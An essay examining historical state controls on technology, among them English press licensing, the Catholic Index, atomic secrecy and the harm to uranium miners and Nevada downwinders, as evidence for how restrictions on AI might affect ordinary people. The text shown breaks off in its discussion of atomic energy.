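# How State Controls on Technology Have Affected Ordinary People, and What That Implies for Restricting AI

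## The question and how the cases were chosen

Some people want governments to restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Others answer that states with the power to restrict technology have usually used it against their own people. Both sides can cite history, since over the past five centuries governments have licensed printers, outlawed alcohol, classified atomic research, vetted medicines and blocked websites.

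The dispute reached the United States Congress in 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, but AI safety experts object that it would still let dangerous work continue, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders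 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

Others fear state power over AI. Mises Wire, the opinion site of the libertarian Mises Institute, warns that a state with an advantage in AI could weaken dissidents and discredit independent journalists. Some critics of a pause think that only a police state could enforce one for long.

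A restriction on AI might avert a disaster and also harm many people who never threatened anyone. Earlier controls on technology give some idea of how large that harm can be, who tends to bear it and what keeps it small.

### Terms

A *control regime* is a set of state rules that limit who may make, own, use or share a technology, product or kind of information, and the means of enforcing those rules. *Outsiders* are people who neither run the regime nor belong to the organisations it favours: the general public, small firms, minorities and foreigners.

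Imagine a country where badly wired radios start a hundred house fires a year. The government allows only licensed shops to sell radios, and thirty large shops can afford the licence. Fires fall to twenty a year, and the price of a radio rises from 10 crowns to 16. Of the extra 6 crowns, 2 pay for inspections and 4 are added profit for the shops, which no longer compete with several hundred market stalls. The army still buys whatever radios it likes.

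The country as a whole is safer, but people in the hill villages are no safer than before. They have no mains electricity and always used battery sets, which never caught fire. They used to buy these sets second-hand from the stalls, but now they pay 16 crowns or go without.

The 4 crowns of added profit are a *rent*, which is income that someone earns because the rules keep competitors out. The army has an *exemption*, which lets some people or bodies, often the state itself, do what the rule forbids others to do. The *distributional effect* is how the gains and losses are divided among townspeople, villagers, shops and stallholders, as distinct from their total. Suppose that ten years later manufacturers have fixed the wiring, the licensed shops have won seats on the licensing board, and the board still turns down every new applicant. This is *capture*, in which a regulator comes to favour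 the interests of the industry or faction that it should control.

Two other patterns could occur in the same country. Under *selective enforcement*, inspectors might raid illegal stalls run by one ethnic minority and leave the others alone. Under *tiered access*, the state might let officials buy every model, townspeople a few and villagers none.

The radio law could pass an ordinary policy assessment even if it left the villagers worse off. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke 2023) explains that conventional cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's total benefits with its total costs, leaving aside who receives them. The traditional defence is that agencies should make net benefits as large as possible and let the legislature correct unfair shares through taxes and transfers. For radios, that would mean taxing the licensed shops and compensating the villagers. This defence is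 reasonable where the legislature actually pays, so we should check each case for compensation rather than assume it.

A regime is *benign* if it leaves outsiders better off than they would have been without it, and if they can contest or end it. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone may care only about the first condition, and on that premise it is hard to argue with them. The second condition matters because regimes change. The radio board did useful work for ten years and then stopped doing any, and removing it would take people with the power to challenge it. The same regime can also affect outsiders differently. The radio law helped townspeople and hurt villagers, so a single verdict would be wrong for one of the two groups.

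### Five questions for every case

1. Who decided on the control?
2. Who was exempt?
3. Who paid, and who gained?
4. Could the people affected contest the rule?
5. How did it end?

An elected legislature, a ministry that rules by decree and a conference of treaty states answer to different people, so who makes a rule affects whose losses anyone counts. Those losses include money, prison, illness, lost work and books that people never got to read. Exemptions reveal much about a rule's purpose. A state that bans a device as too dangerous for anyone, but keeps it for its own police, has shifted power as well as reduced danger. A right to contest a rule may be worthless in practice, so the test is whether anybody used it and won. A system of controls can end by repeal, collapse or neglect, and some have not ended.

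The Sanders and Casar bill is a useful test case. Congress would decide, and a cabinet-level agency with an expert advisory board would enforce the rules. The ban applies to every "person or entity", and a great deal depends on whether "entity" includes the armed forces and the intelligence services. Sanders and Casar's summary lists no exemptions and no procedure for appealing the agency's decisions. A bill's full text normally settles such details, which may matter as much to outsiders as the ban itself.

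### Why the cases people remember mislead

People remember notorious regimes more readily than quiet successes. Hardly anyone can name the official who wrote their town's building code, though most people can name a censor or a secret police force.

Even careful work tilts this way. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which grew out of a request by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defend historical comparison as a form of evidence and discuss at length three cases that went badly: the weak security of the early internet, the tobacco industry's campaign against research on smoking, and the energy industry's internal knowledge of climate change. They give much less space to pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, which they count as successes. They explain that the lessons of these successes take fewer words to tell, and that the brevity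 does not mean successes are rarer. That is probably right, but the brevity also makes successes easier to forget. The three long cases are mostly failures to act in time, so they leave a reader wanting more regulation, while a history of censorship, equally full of notorious episodes, would leave the same reader wanting less.

Advocates choose their cases more deliberately. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a worldwide means of pausing AI, takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, both of which have international inspectors, as its strongest precedents for binding rules. An opponent of state power would more naturally start with internet filtering in China. People who agree on a case can still disagree about its lessons. According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars disagree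 about the role of secrecy in managing such technologies. They tend to draw warnings from the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, but some also value failed radical proposals for widening the options governments could consider.

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, by the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), gives the standard account of what goes wrong when people choose cases by their outcome. Geddes argued that if a scholar wants to know why some countries grew rich quickly and studies only those countries, the scholar can find out what they have in common, but can't tell whether it had anything to do with growth without also looking at countries that grew slowly.

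Her main example was the popular claim that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Many analysts had drawn this conclusion from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments kept workers and unions under tight control. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and frequent legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly under state control, or very severe violence against workers), then compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world the figure was 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as those in fast-growing ones. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a test with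 more variables might still uncover an effect.

The argument applies directly to controls on technology. A list of history's worst censors and surveillance states can't show that restricting technology leads to oppression. Every state on it restricted some technology, but it leaves out countries that licensed their pharmacists and stayed free. A list of only successful safety rules would mislead in the opposite direction, because it would leave out the restrictions that harmed people.

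Choosing cases because they are familiar can introduce the same bias. In the period Geddes examined, East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so a specialist who studied East Asia simply because it was familiar came close to selecting for growth. Taking every example of technology control from dictatorships would have a similar effect, since outsiders in a dictatorship have fewer ways to resist any rule, good or bad. Wanting to understand only a single regime does not remove the problem. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney 1996) argues that selection bias should worry researchers who study a few cases in depth even if they have no interest in generalising.

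The date at which a history stops can matter as much as the choice of case. Another of Geddes's examples, the economist Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, stopped at 1961. Inflation had fallen from 84 percent in 1955 to 5 percent in 1960, and was 10 percent in 1961. Hirschman suggested that rival groups would eventually learn that pushing prices up was futile. There was no sign of this in the following years, and hyperinflation began in 1973. A history of American alcohol prohibition that stopped after its first year would have the same weakness, and any judgement of the orders on AI that the United States government issued in 2026 unavoidably has it too.

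Even a perfect sample would leave another problem. To judge a control, we have to compare what happened with the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the control, and nobody observes that. A control that works can therefore easily look unnecessary. In the radio country, eighty households a year escape a fire without knowing it, while every stallholder knows exactly what he lost.

The benefits that a control prevents are just as hard to see. A village child who never heard a radio does not know what she missed, and patients cannot protest about a medicine that no company developed. Officials can also credit a rule with preventing a harm that would not have happened even without it.

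Historians can partly address this by comparing trends before and after a rule, or by looking at similar places that did without it. Bommasani and colleagues focus on moments when regulation could plausibly have changed the outcome. They also point out that we can predict a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without watching one explode. That reasoning is strong where the science is settled, as it is for a bomb, but weaker for AI, where they acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are.

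### The eight cases

The cases are licensed printing and banned books in early modern Europe, atomic energy, alcohol prohibition in the United States, American drug approval, controls on encryption, the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, internet control in China and Iran, and the 2026 United States orders on *frontier models*, AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

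The cases were chosen to vary in type of government, purpose and outcome. Monarchs and churches imposed some of these controls, elected legislatures imposed others, and one rests on a treaty among nearly all the world's states. Some were meant to protect health, some to guard military secrets and some to suppress opinions. Some mostly helped the public, some mostly harmed it, and several did some of each.

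Choosing varied cases is better than choosing only horrors or only triumphs, but it falls well short of random sampling. Geddes made this point about Theda Skocpol's well-known book on social revolutions, which explains the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by military pressure from abroad. Skocpol added a few countries that had escaped revolution, which Geddes called a step in the right direction. Geddes then tested the link with military pressure on Latin American countries whose social structure fitted the theory. She found seven defeats in war, each with invasion or loss of territory, that were not followed by revolution within twenty years, and only one that was, in Bolivia.

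A random sample was not possible because nobody has a list of all control regimes, and it isn't clear how to count them. Counting every town's building code as a separate regime would fill the list with harmless safety rules, while counting only nationwide bans would make control regimes look much more harmful. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars quite commonly admit to picking their cases for practical reasons and building the comparison afterwards. Practical reasons also affected the choice here, because a case is usable only if the records show who was harmed. This favours large and much-studied states. Three of the eight cases are wholly American, and the United States plays a large part in several others.

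Because the eight regimes were chosen partly for their outcomes, the proportion that turned out well or badly is not evidence of how often such regimes do. Any probability estimate for a future AI regime therefore needs other evidence as well. The cases can still test general claims, since one well-documented benign regime is enough to refute the claim that states always abuse these powers, and one harmful regime is enough to refute the claim that good intentions suffice. As Geddes herself stressed, close study of cases chosen for their outcomes can also trace in detail how an outcome came about, suggest plausible causes and reveal facts that existing theories cannot explain.

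## Licensed printing and banned books in early modern Europe

Printing with movable type spread across Europe in the decades after 1450, and rulers and bishops soon tried to control it. Officials could review a text before it was printed or ban a book already on sale. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* calls these *censura praevia* and *censura repressiva*. England relied mostly on approval before printing. The Catholic Church also required approval, but its best-known instrument was the Index, a list of banned books.

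### A guild with the right to search

The Stationers' Company was a London guild of book makers and sellers, which printers began to join after their craft reached England in 1476. In 1557 Queen Mary, a Catholic who wanted to suppress Protestant books, gave the guild a royal charter. The charter gave the Company exclusive control over printing in England, according to Deazley's (2008) *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*. The Company could also search premises and houses for seditious or heretical books, according to Shakespeare Documented's *Worshipful Company of Stationers and Newspaper Makers*. After Mary died in 1558, her Protestant sister Elizabeth kept the charter, and the Company began searching for Catholic books.

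The Stationers' Company had its own financial reasons to search for hidden presses. By 1565 it was granting individual printers the sole right to print a particular text, and a press that printed heretical tracts could just as easily print cheap copies of a Stationer's schoolbook. A raid therefore protected both the Crown and the guild's income. Literary Print Culture's *The Stationers' Company* notes that the charter also shielded members from outside competition. In return for this monopoly, the Crown got inspectors who knew the trade and cost it almost nothing.

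The Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, tightened the arrangement in 1586 with a decree that confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. The decree also banned new presses until the number of presses had fallen, and required the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London to approve books in advance. A stricter decree followed in 1637. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641 but brought licensing back on its own authority in 1643, which prompted John Milton to write *Areopagitica*, a defence of unlicensed printing.

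After the monarchy returned in 1660, Parliament passed the Licensing Act of 1662, which borrowed heavily from the 1637 decree (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*). The Act banned "heretical seditious schismatical or offensive" books (Free Speech History, *1662*). An author needed a licence from the official responsible for the book's subject: senior judges for law, a secretary of state for history and politics, and the archbishop or the bishop for theology and most other subjects. The printer then entered the title in the Company's register and printed the licence at the front of the book.

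The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* barred anyone from becoming a master printer until the number of masters had fallen to twenty, and then kept it at that number. It allowed only four master letter founders, the craftsmen who cast metal type, and the archbishop helped to choose a replacement when one died. Type was hard to make in secret, so limiting the number of founders also made it harder for illegal presses to get type.

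Enforcement again mixed public and private power. Search warrants could come from a secretary of state or from the master and wardens of the Stationers' Company, who were looking for their own competitors. However, searching the house of a nobleman or of anyone outside the book trade required a special warrant from the king or a secretary of state.

The Act also confirmed the Stationers' registered titles and the royal patents, which gave their holders the sole right to print particular works or whole classes of book. Anyone who imported a foreign edition of a protected title forfeited the books and owed 6 shillings and 8 pence for each copy, whether the book was dangerous or harmless. Readers paid more for their books, and the monopoly profits went to the rights holders, who were increasingly booksellers rather than printers. Journeyman printers gained little, because the cap on masters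 stopped them from opening their own shops.

### Why Parliament let licensing lapse

The Act had already lapsed once, from 1679 to 1685. After its revival it was due to expire in 1693, but Parliament briefly extended it twice. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the House of Commons deliberately let it lapse for the last time in 1695 because each extension had prompted more complaints from constituents.

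The philosopher John Locke supplied some of the arguments through his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. In 1693 Locke urged Clarke to consider book buyers as well as booksellers. He argued that the Stationers' monopoly over ancient Latin authors left scholars with bad editions at high prices, according to the document archive Primary Sources on Copyright. The following year he wrote a memorandum that went through the Act point by point.

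Free Speech History's *1695* presents Locke's case as one about monopoly and property rather than a free press, and he did object strongly to officers searching houses on mere suspicion. But in the same memorandum he asked why a man should not print whatever he may lawfully say, and answer for it afterwards if he breaks the law, so he plainly cared about press freedom too.

The Commons gave narrower reasons for letting the Act die. These included the Company's power to extort money from publishers, the lack of any fixed limit on licensers' fees, and valuable foreign books going mouldy at the customs house. They also objected that the Act punished customs officers for opening a box of books without a censor present, although an officer could hardly know what was in the box before he opened it. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay, whom Kazan quotes, remarked that these objections all concerned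 details and did not address whether unlicensed printing was good for society. The monopoly had given the Crown willing enforcers, but it had also left many people with practical grievances unrelated to heresy.

New newspapers appeared in London within months after licensing ended in 1695. England's first daily, the *Daily Courant*, followed in 1702, and printers set up in provincial towns such as Bristol and Norwich. Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway, since the country was getting richer and its politics more competitive. But news publications had also multiplied when controls collapsed in 1641 and when the Act lapsed in 1679. Political crises help explain those two increases, but there was no comparable crisis in 1695, and this time the growth lasted. The end of licensing therefore very likely caused much of it.

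Authors could still go to prison for what they wrote. Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory in 1703 for a satirical pamphlet, and a stamp tax made newspapers more expensive from 1712. But the government now had to prosecute writers in open court instead of quietly refusing a licence.

The booksellers lobbied for years to get their protection back. In 1710 Parliament passed the first copyright statute, which gave new books 14 years of protection, with 14 more if the author was still alive, and gave books already in print 21 years. The leading London booksellers went on claiming that their rights lasted for ever, and they kept earning monopoly profits until the House of Lords ruled against them in 1774, almost eighty years after the censorship ended.

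### The Index and who could read past it

The Catholic Church had no single guild to rely on and had to work through many governments. The University of Paris issued the first formal index of forbidden books in 1544 (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, *Freedom of the Press?*, 2021), and Louvain, Venice and other places followed with their own. Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion. The Church banned those because their authors had left the Catholic faith. *Freedom of the Press?*, in a later draft from 2023, describes how strongly printers and booksellers objected. Protest had some effect, since the Church replaced the list in 1564 with one that won wider acceptance in Italy.

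Ordinary readers had little protection. They could be excommunicated and have their property confiscated for keeping a banned book, and the confiscated property helped pay for the Inquisition that enforced the ban. In Venice, government inspectors searched the customs house, shops and storehouses, fined booksellers and burned the banned books they found.

Some people could lawfully read banned books with written permission from bishops, inquisitors or the Church's offices in Rome. Permission went mainly to clergy who needed to refute heresy and to scholars, physicians and lawyers who could show a professional need. Under the rules of 1564, even reading a Catholic translation of the Bible in the local language required written permission, which a bishop or inquisitor could give on the advice of the reader's priest. In this tiered system, a shopkeeper without Latin or connections had the least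 access.

Approved printers did well. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, for example, published more than forty editions of one authorised prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. The Catholic Church published the last edition of its Index of Forbidden Books in 1948 and abolished the Index in 1966.

### What happened to Italian scholarship

In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to measure how much the Index harmed Italian scholarship. They gathered data on almost 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, counted each one's publications in modern library catalogues, and checked who appeared in the Index. The counts include later editions, so they reflect lasting fame as well as work done at the time.

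Median publications per published scholar, from Blasutto and de la Croix:

| | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–1679 | 1680–1749 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Britain and Ireland | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| France | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Spain and Portugal | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |

The pattern fits the censorship explanation fairly well. Spain censored thoroughly and declined the most, while Catholic France, which mostly did not accept the Roman Index, declined less than Italy. The Church also censored the best scholars most heavily at first. In the sixteenth century, censored authors had far more publications than others, but the gap later narrowed, and the share of scholars with a censored work fell from 11 percent to 5 percent. Either the Church changed its targets or the most talented people stopped writing things it might ban. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable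 Roman mathematician, gave up mathematics and became an authority on canon law.

Blasutto and de la Croix built a model to separate the effect of censorship from other causes. In it, books are either orthodox or unorthodox. Each generation reads some of both, keeps the best ideas of each kind and adds its own. Printers then choose which kind to publish, partly according to quality. When the Church removes some unorthodox books, the next generation has less to build on, so its unorthodox work gets worse and more people switch to orthodox subjects. This loss grows with each generation. In the estimated model, removing 18 percent of unorthodox books was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52 percent in 1470–1550 to 29 percent in 1680–1750.

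Without censorship, they conclude, average log publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher in 1680–1749, at 6.0 instead of 4.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar, not 43 percent more. In other versions of the model, the gain in log publications ranges from 27 to 59 percent. Had Italian incomes not fallen, the gain would have been only 12 percent.

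About half of the loss came from talent moving to safe subjects, though that share depends partly on how overlapping effects are counted. The missing books alone would account for 68 percent of the loss and the change of subjects alone for 83 percent, so Blasutto and de la Croix divided the overlap in proportion.

A sixfold effect is very large for a single policy. Without censorship, Italy would have finished the period slightly ahead of Britain, so in the model censorship accounts for all of Italy's fall behind. A model can only divide a decline among the causes its designers include, and historians have also blamed restrictive guilds, plague, war and the shift of trade to the Atlantic. Censorship probably did hold back Italian scholarship, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

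Banning a book did not always harm its author. The Church put the poet John Barclay on the Index in 1608, yet he moved to Rome in 1616 at the Pope's invitation and lived there until his death. Later readers and students lost more, and most of them could not have known what the bans had kept from them.

### Printers and cities

Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert studied how book bans affected printers. They matched the authors listed on nine sixteenth-century indexes of banned books to a catalogue of books printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index, they compared how often printers in cities within 500 kilometres published the listed authors before and after the ban. They used unlisted authors as a benchmark to account for any general rise or fall in printing.

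After the Paris index of 1544, the chance that a given city printed a given banned author in a given decade fell by 1.5 percentage points. In the 2021 version of the study, that was a fall of about two thirds, from 2.3 percent. The 2023 draft finds the same 1.5-point drop but reports it as a 23 percent fall, which implies a much higher starting rate. Censorship clearly reduced the printing of banned authors, but the percentage fall depends heavily on which authors and cities are in the sample.

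Banning books worked best where a government backed the ban. The Venetian index reduced the chance of printing a banned author by 3.0 percentage points inside Venice's territory and by 1.2 points outside it. The Spanish index made almost no difference, probably because the Inquisition had already frightened printers away from such books. Some of the trade moved from Paris to Lyon and other provincial towns, and to Holland.

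Censorship may also have influenced where people moved. In *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), a summary of their research, Becker and colleagues report that German cities that defied the Index attracted more famous people. The 2023 draft extends this to 7,495 European towns. A city that printed 10 percent more forbidden books in one decade drew about 0.4 percent more famous newcomers in the next. The books may not have caused even this small increase, since a tolerant city could attract both bold printers and bold thinkers.

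The 2021 version also reports that defiant cities grew 10.8 to 12.4 percent more by 1600. This result deserves little weight, because the 2023 draft leaves out city growth and the printed formula for the change in a city's share of forbidden books subtracts the later share from the earlier one. Taken literally, that formula would reverse the finding.

### Did the sultans ban printing?

Many histories describe harsher control in the Ottoman Empire. In the usual version, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012), by the economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin, argues that Ottoman rulers had good reason to block printing because they depended on religious scholars for legitimacy, and printing threatened those scholars' hold over knowledge. The rulers adopted gunpowder weapons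 quickly, it argues, because these posed no such threat.

The historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support the story that Ottoman sultans banned printing, in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). Her paper *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story from early modern European writers to nineteenth-century Ottomans and then to twentieth-century historians, who made it standard. She thinks the Europeans were looking for a reason why the Ottomans had not followed Europe's path.

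*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) quotes an early European report that the Ottomans could not "be induced as yet to use printing" because they thought printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures. The report describes reluctance rather than a prohibition, but it shows how the story of an Ottoman ban could grow. Pearse also relays the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that any restriction may have covered only non-Muslims printing in the language of the Muslim rulers. Jewish printers were certainly producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century.

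Ottoman printing did start late. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened the first Muslim-run Turkish press in Istanbul only in the 1720s, and printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest a century later, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. The legitimacy argument could explain part of the delay even without a formal ban, since rulers can discourage a technology by declining to support it. But weak demand or a preference for manuscripts could have caused the same delay without any state control. The 1727 decree authorising Müteferrika's press does survive, and it lists as many as ten benefits of printing.

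## Atomic energy: secrecy, exposure and non-proliferation

The state controlled atomic energy from the start, whereas early modern censors tried to control a trade that was already in private hands. The United States Army built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, and Congress then had to decide who else could have the technology and who could know about it.

### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

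In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress chose "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. *Security Classification of Information* recounts how control passed from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC ran the weapons factories, paid for research, promoted peaceful uses and was responsible for the safety of all this work. Staff concerned about radiation therefore reported to the same commissioners as staff who needed more uranium.

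The Act also created a new kind of secret called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or generating power from it, unless the AEC had decided to release it. Unlike an ordinary military secret, which an official has to classify, restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone from library books. Lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

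The rule has rarely come before a court. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

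By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain had atomic bombs, and American companies wanted to build power stations. Congress passed a new Act that year, declaring atomic energy "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". Private firms could build and run reactors under AEC licences, cleared firms could see some restricted data, and inventors could patent civilian uses. The government could also share more with its allies than Congress had allowed in *Public Law 235* (1951). The government kept ownership of all fissionable material until 1964.

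In 1957 Congress capped the total damages for a reactor accident at $560 million, most of which would come from taxpayers. The cap protected the new industry, possibly at the expense of people living near reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress broke up the agency in 1974.

### The uranium miners

The AEC needed uranium ore to make bombs, so in 1948 it promised to buy all the uranium American mines could produce, at a guaranteed price. Hundreds of mines opened in Arizona, New Mexico, Utah and Colorado, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, worked in them. The fullest official account of what happened to the miners is *The Uranium Miners*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed and which reported in 1995.

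Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that collects underground. Radon decays into solid particles, which stick to dust and lodge in the lungs. Researchers had known since 1879 that miners in the Ore Mountains of central Europe were dying of lung cancer, and by 1932 Germany and Czechoslovakia treated it as an occupational disease. Radon levels in the American mines were even higher, though ordinary ventilation could have removed most of the danger. Radon's role remained in doubt because the calculated dose to the lungs looked too small to cause cancer. In 1951 William Bale and John Harley worked out how much radiation the trapped particles deliver, which raised the estimated dose 76-fold.

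The Public Health Service (PHS), a federal agency, began measuring radon in the mines in 1949 and examining miners soon afterwards. It had no right to enter private mines, and the owners let its researchers in on condition that they did not "alarm the miners". In June 1952 a press release announced that the study had found no evidence of damage to health. This was true, but lung cancer takes ten years or more to develop and few of the men had worked that long. A survey of 157 mines that summer found radiation above the PHS's limit in 78 percent of them. A consent form the PHS gave miners in 1960 still did not mention any risk from the work.

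In 1952, the cancer researcher Wilhelm Hueper planned to tell Colorado doctors about the European deaths. By his account, his director ordered him, at an AEC official's request, to leave the deaths out of his talk, and he stayed away instead.

The AEC could have acted on uranium, as it did on beryllium, a toxic metal it also needed for bombs. In both industries it was the main or only customer, and its legal power over private producers was doubtful. But beryllium made people ill quickly, and newspapers reported the deaths of five people who lived near a plant in Ohio. In 1948 the AEC's New York office made its beryllium suppliers keep to an exposure limit, and ACHRE reports that nobody in those plants contracted the disease afterwards. The same office wanted safety terms in the uranium contracts. The AEC moved uranium buying to Washington, outside that office's control, and the office's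 director and many of its staff resigned.

AEC lawyers maintained that the agency had no authority over safety in private mines. The AEC did own some mines, which it leased out. In 1959 it finally had these inspected and closed the worst sections until the operators fixed them. Radon levels there fell sharply within ten months. Private mines had no enforceable federal standard until 1967, when the Secretary of Labor issued one under a 1936 law.

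By 1990, lung cancer had killed 410 of the roughly 4,100 miners in the PHS study, compared with about 75 expected deaths. NIOSH, the federal occupational health institute that took over the study, counted 371 lung cancer deaths among white miners, where 64 were expected, and 34 among the other miners, mainly Navajo, where 10 were expected. NIOSH thinks white miners fared worse because more of them smoked.

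But smoking can't explain the whole excess. *Radon exposure and lung cancer* reports that among miners who had never smoked, those with the heaviest radon exposure died of lung cancer at 6.3 times the normal rate, while those with the lightest exposure died of it at a quarter of the normal rate. Nearly half of the never-smokers who died of lung cancer were American Indians.

Their families were exposed too. Arnold (2014), in *Once Upon a Mine*, describes houses built with mine waste and Navajo children swimming in water pumped out of the mines. The Environmental Protection Agency has mapped 521 abandoned uranium mines on the Navajo reservation.

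Formal secrecy explains less of this than one might expect. ACHRE found no evidence that officials had relied on national security as a reason for leaving the mines unventilated. TIME reported that Colorado's governor, Steve McNichols, complained to the press that the federal government's reluctance to share information had held back state efforts. But Colorado's health department had helped request the PHS study, and state officials received its interim report in 1952.

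An ordinary bureaucratic arrangement and an agreement to keep the miners ignorant probably did the most damage. Under the arrangement, each agency could say that the mines were somebody else's job. Official secrecy made this easier to sustain. When an AEC doctor told a meeting in January 1956 that the plan was to "sit tight", the transcript was secret, so no miner or newspaper could object.

### Downwind of the Nevada tests

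Between 1951 and 1962, the United States exploded 100 nuclear devices at or above ground level at its Nevada test site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). Test managers preferred days when the wind blew away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so much of the fallout drifted over ranches and small towns in Nevada and Utah. In a 1957 booklet, the Atomic Energy Commission told local people that their best action was not to worry about fallout.

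The AEC did warn one group, the makers of photographic film. In 1951 Eastman Kodak detected fallout at its plant in Rochester, New York, and threatened to sue, because radiation fogs film. The AEC agreed to tell film manufacturers in advance about tests and where the fallout would probably go, but it gave dairy farmers no such notice.

A warning would have helped them. Fallout contains iodine-131, which settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid of anyone who drinks it. Children get the largest doses because they drink more milk and have smaller thyroids. Half of the iodine-131 decays every eight days, so a family that switched to powdered milk for a few weeks after each test would have avoided most of the dose.

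In the early 1980s Congress asked for an estimate of the damage, and the National Cancer Institute published its dose study in 1997. The study found that the tests had exposed people in all 48 mainland states. Its central estimate was 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer over the lifetimes of those exposed, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because both the doses and the risk per unit of dose are uncertain. These are cases, not deaths, and doctors can usually treat thyroid cancer successfully. The Institute of Medicine reviewed the study in 1999 and thought that an excess of this general size was plausible, but that nobody could say which individuals it had affected.

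There is less direct evidence. University of Utah researchers examined about 2,500 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona during the tests and found more thyroid tumours among those with higher doses. The study found only 19 tumours, 8 of them cancers. The tests very likely caused thousands of thyroid cancers, but the evidence for this comes mostly from calculations based on doses and from the effects of radiation on people elsewhere.

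### Experiments on patients

Silence was a condition of access in the miners' case, and in Nevada it kept the tests running. Officials recorded a different motive for secrecy about the government's experiments on human subjects. According to the Energy Department, the cases ACHRE examined include the injection of plutonium into 18 hospital patients, research on prisoners, and studies of patients given whole-body radiation. Doctors gave the plutonium injections between 1945 and 1947 to learn how fast the body gets rid of the metal and use that to set safe limits for weapons workers. Few if any of the patients knew what they were being injected with.

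In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), instructed its Oak Ridge office to keep secret any document that referred to experiments with humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Patients' medical records would not have helped a foreign power build a bomb, so the instruction protected the AEC and its doctors, and it left patients unable to sue over experiments they did not know had happened.

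The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, whose mandate covered 1944 to 1974, identified about 4,000 federally sponsored experiments. Most used small tracer doses that probably hurt nobody, so the total is a poor measure of the harm done. Congressional subcommittee staff had reported on some of the experiments in the 1980s without much public reaction. The public reacted more strongly in 1993, when the reporter Eileen Welsome published the names of several plutonium patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. In 1996, almost fifty years after the plutonium series ended, the government paid $4.8 million to settle with the families of twelve people who had received radioactive injections.

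### Courts and compensation

Courts gave almost nothing to the miners or to the downwinders, as people in the path of the fallout call themselves. In *Begay v. United States* (Copple, 1984), the judge found the government immune from the Navajo miners' suit, though he wrote that their situation "cries for redress". The same year, another federal judge ruled in favour of downwinders or their families in ten of 24 test cases. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 1987, also on grounds of immunity.

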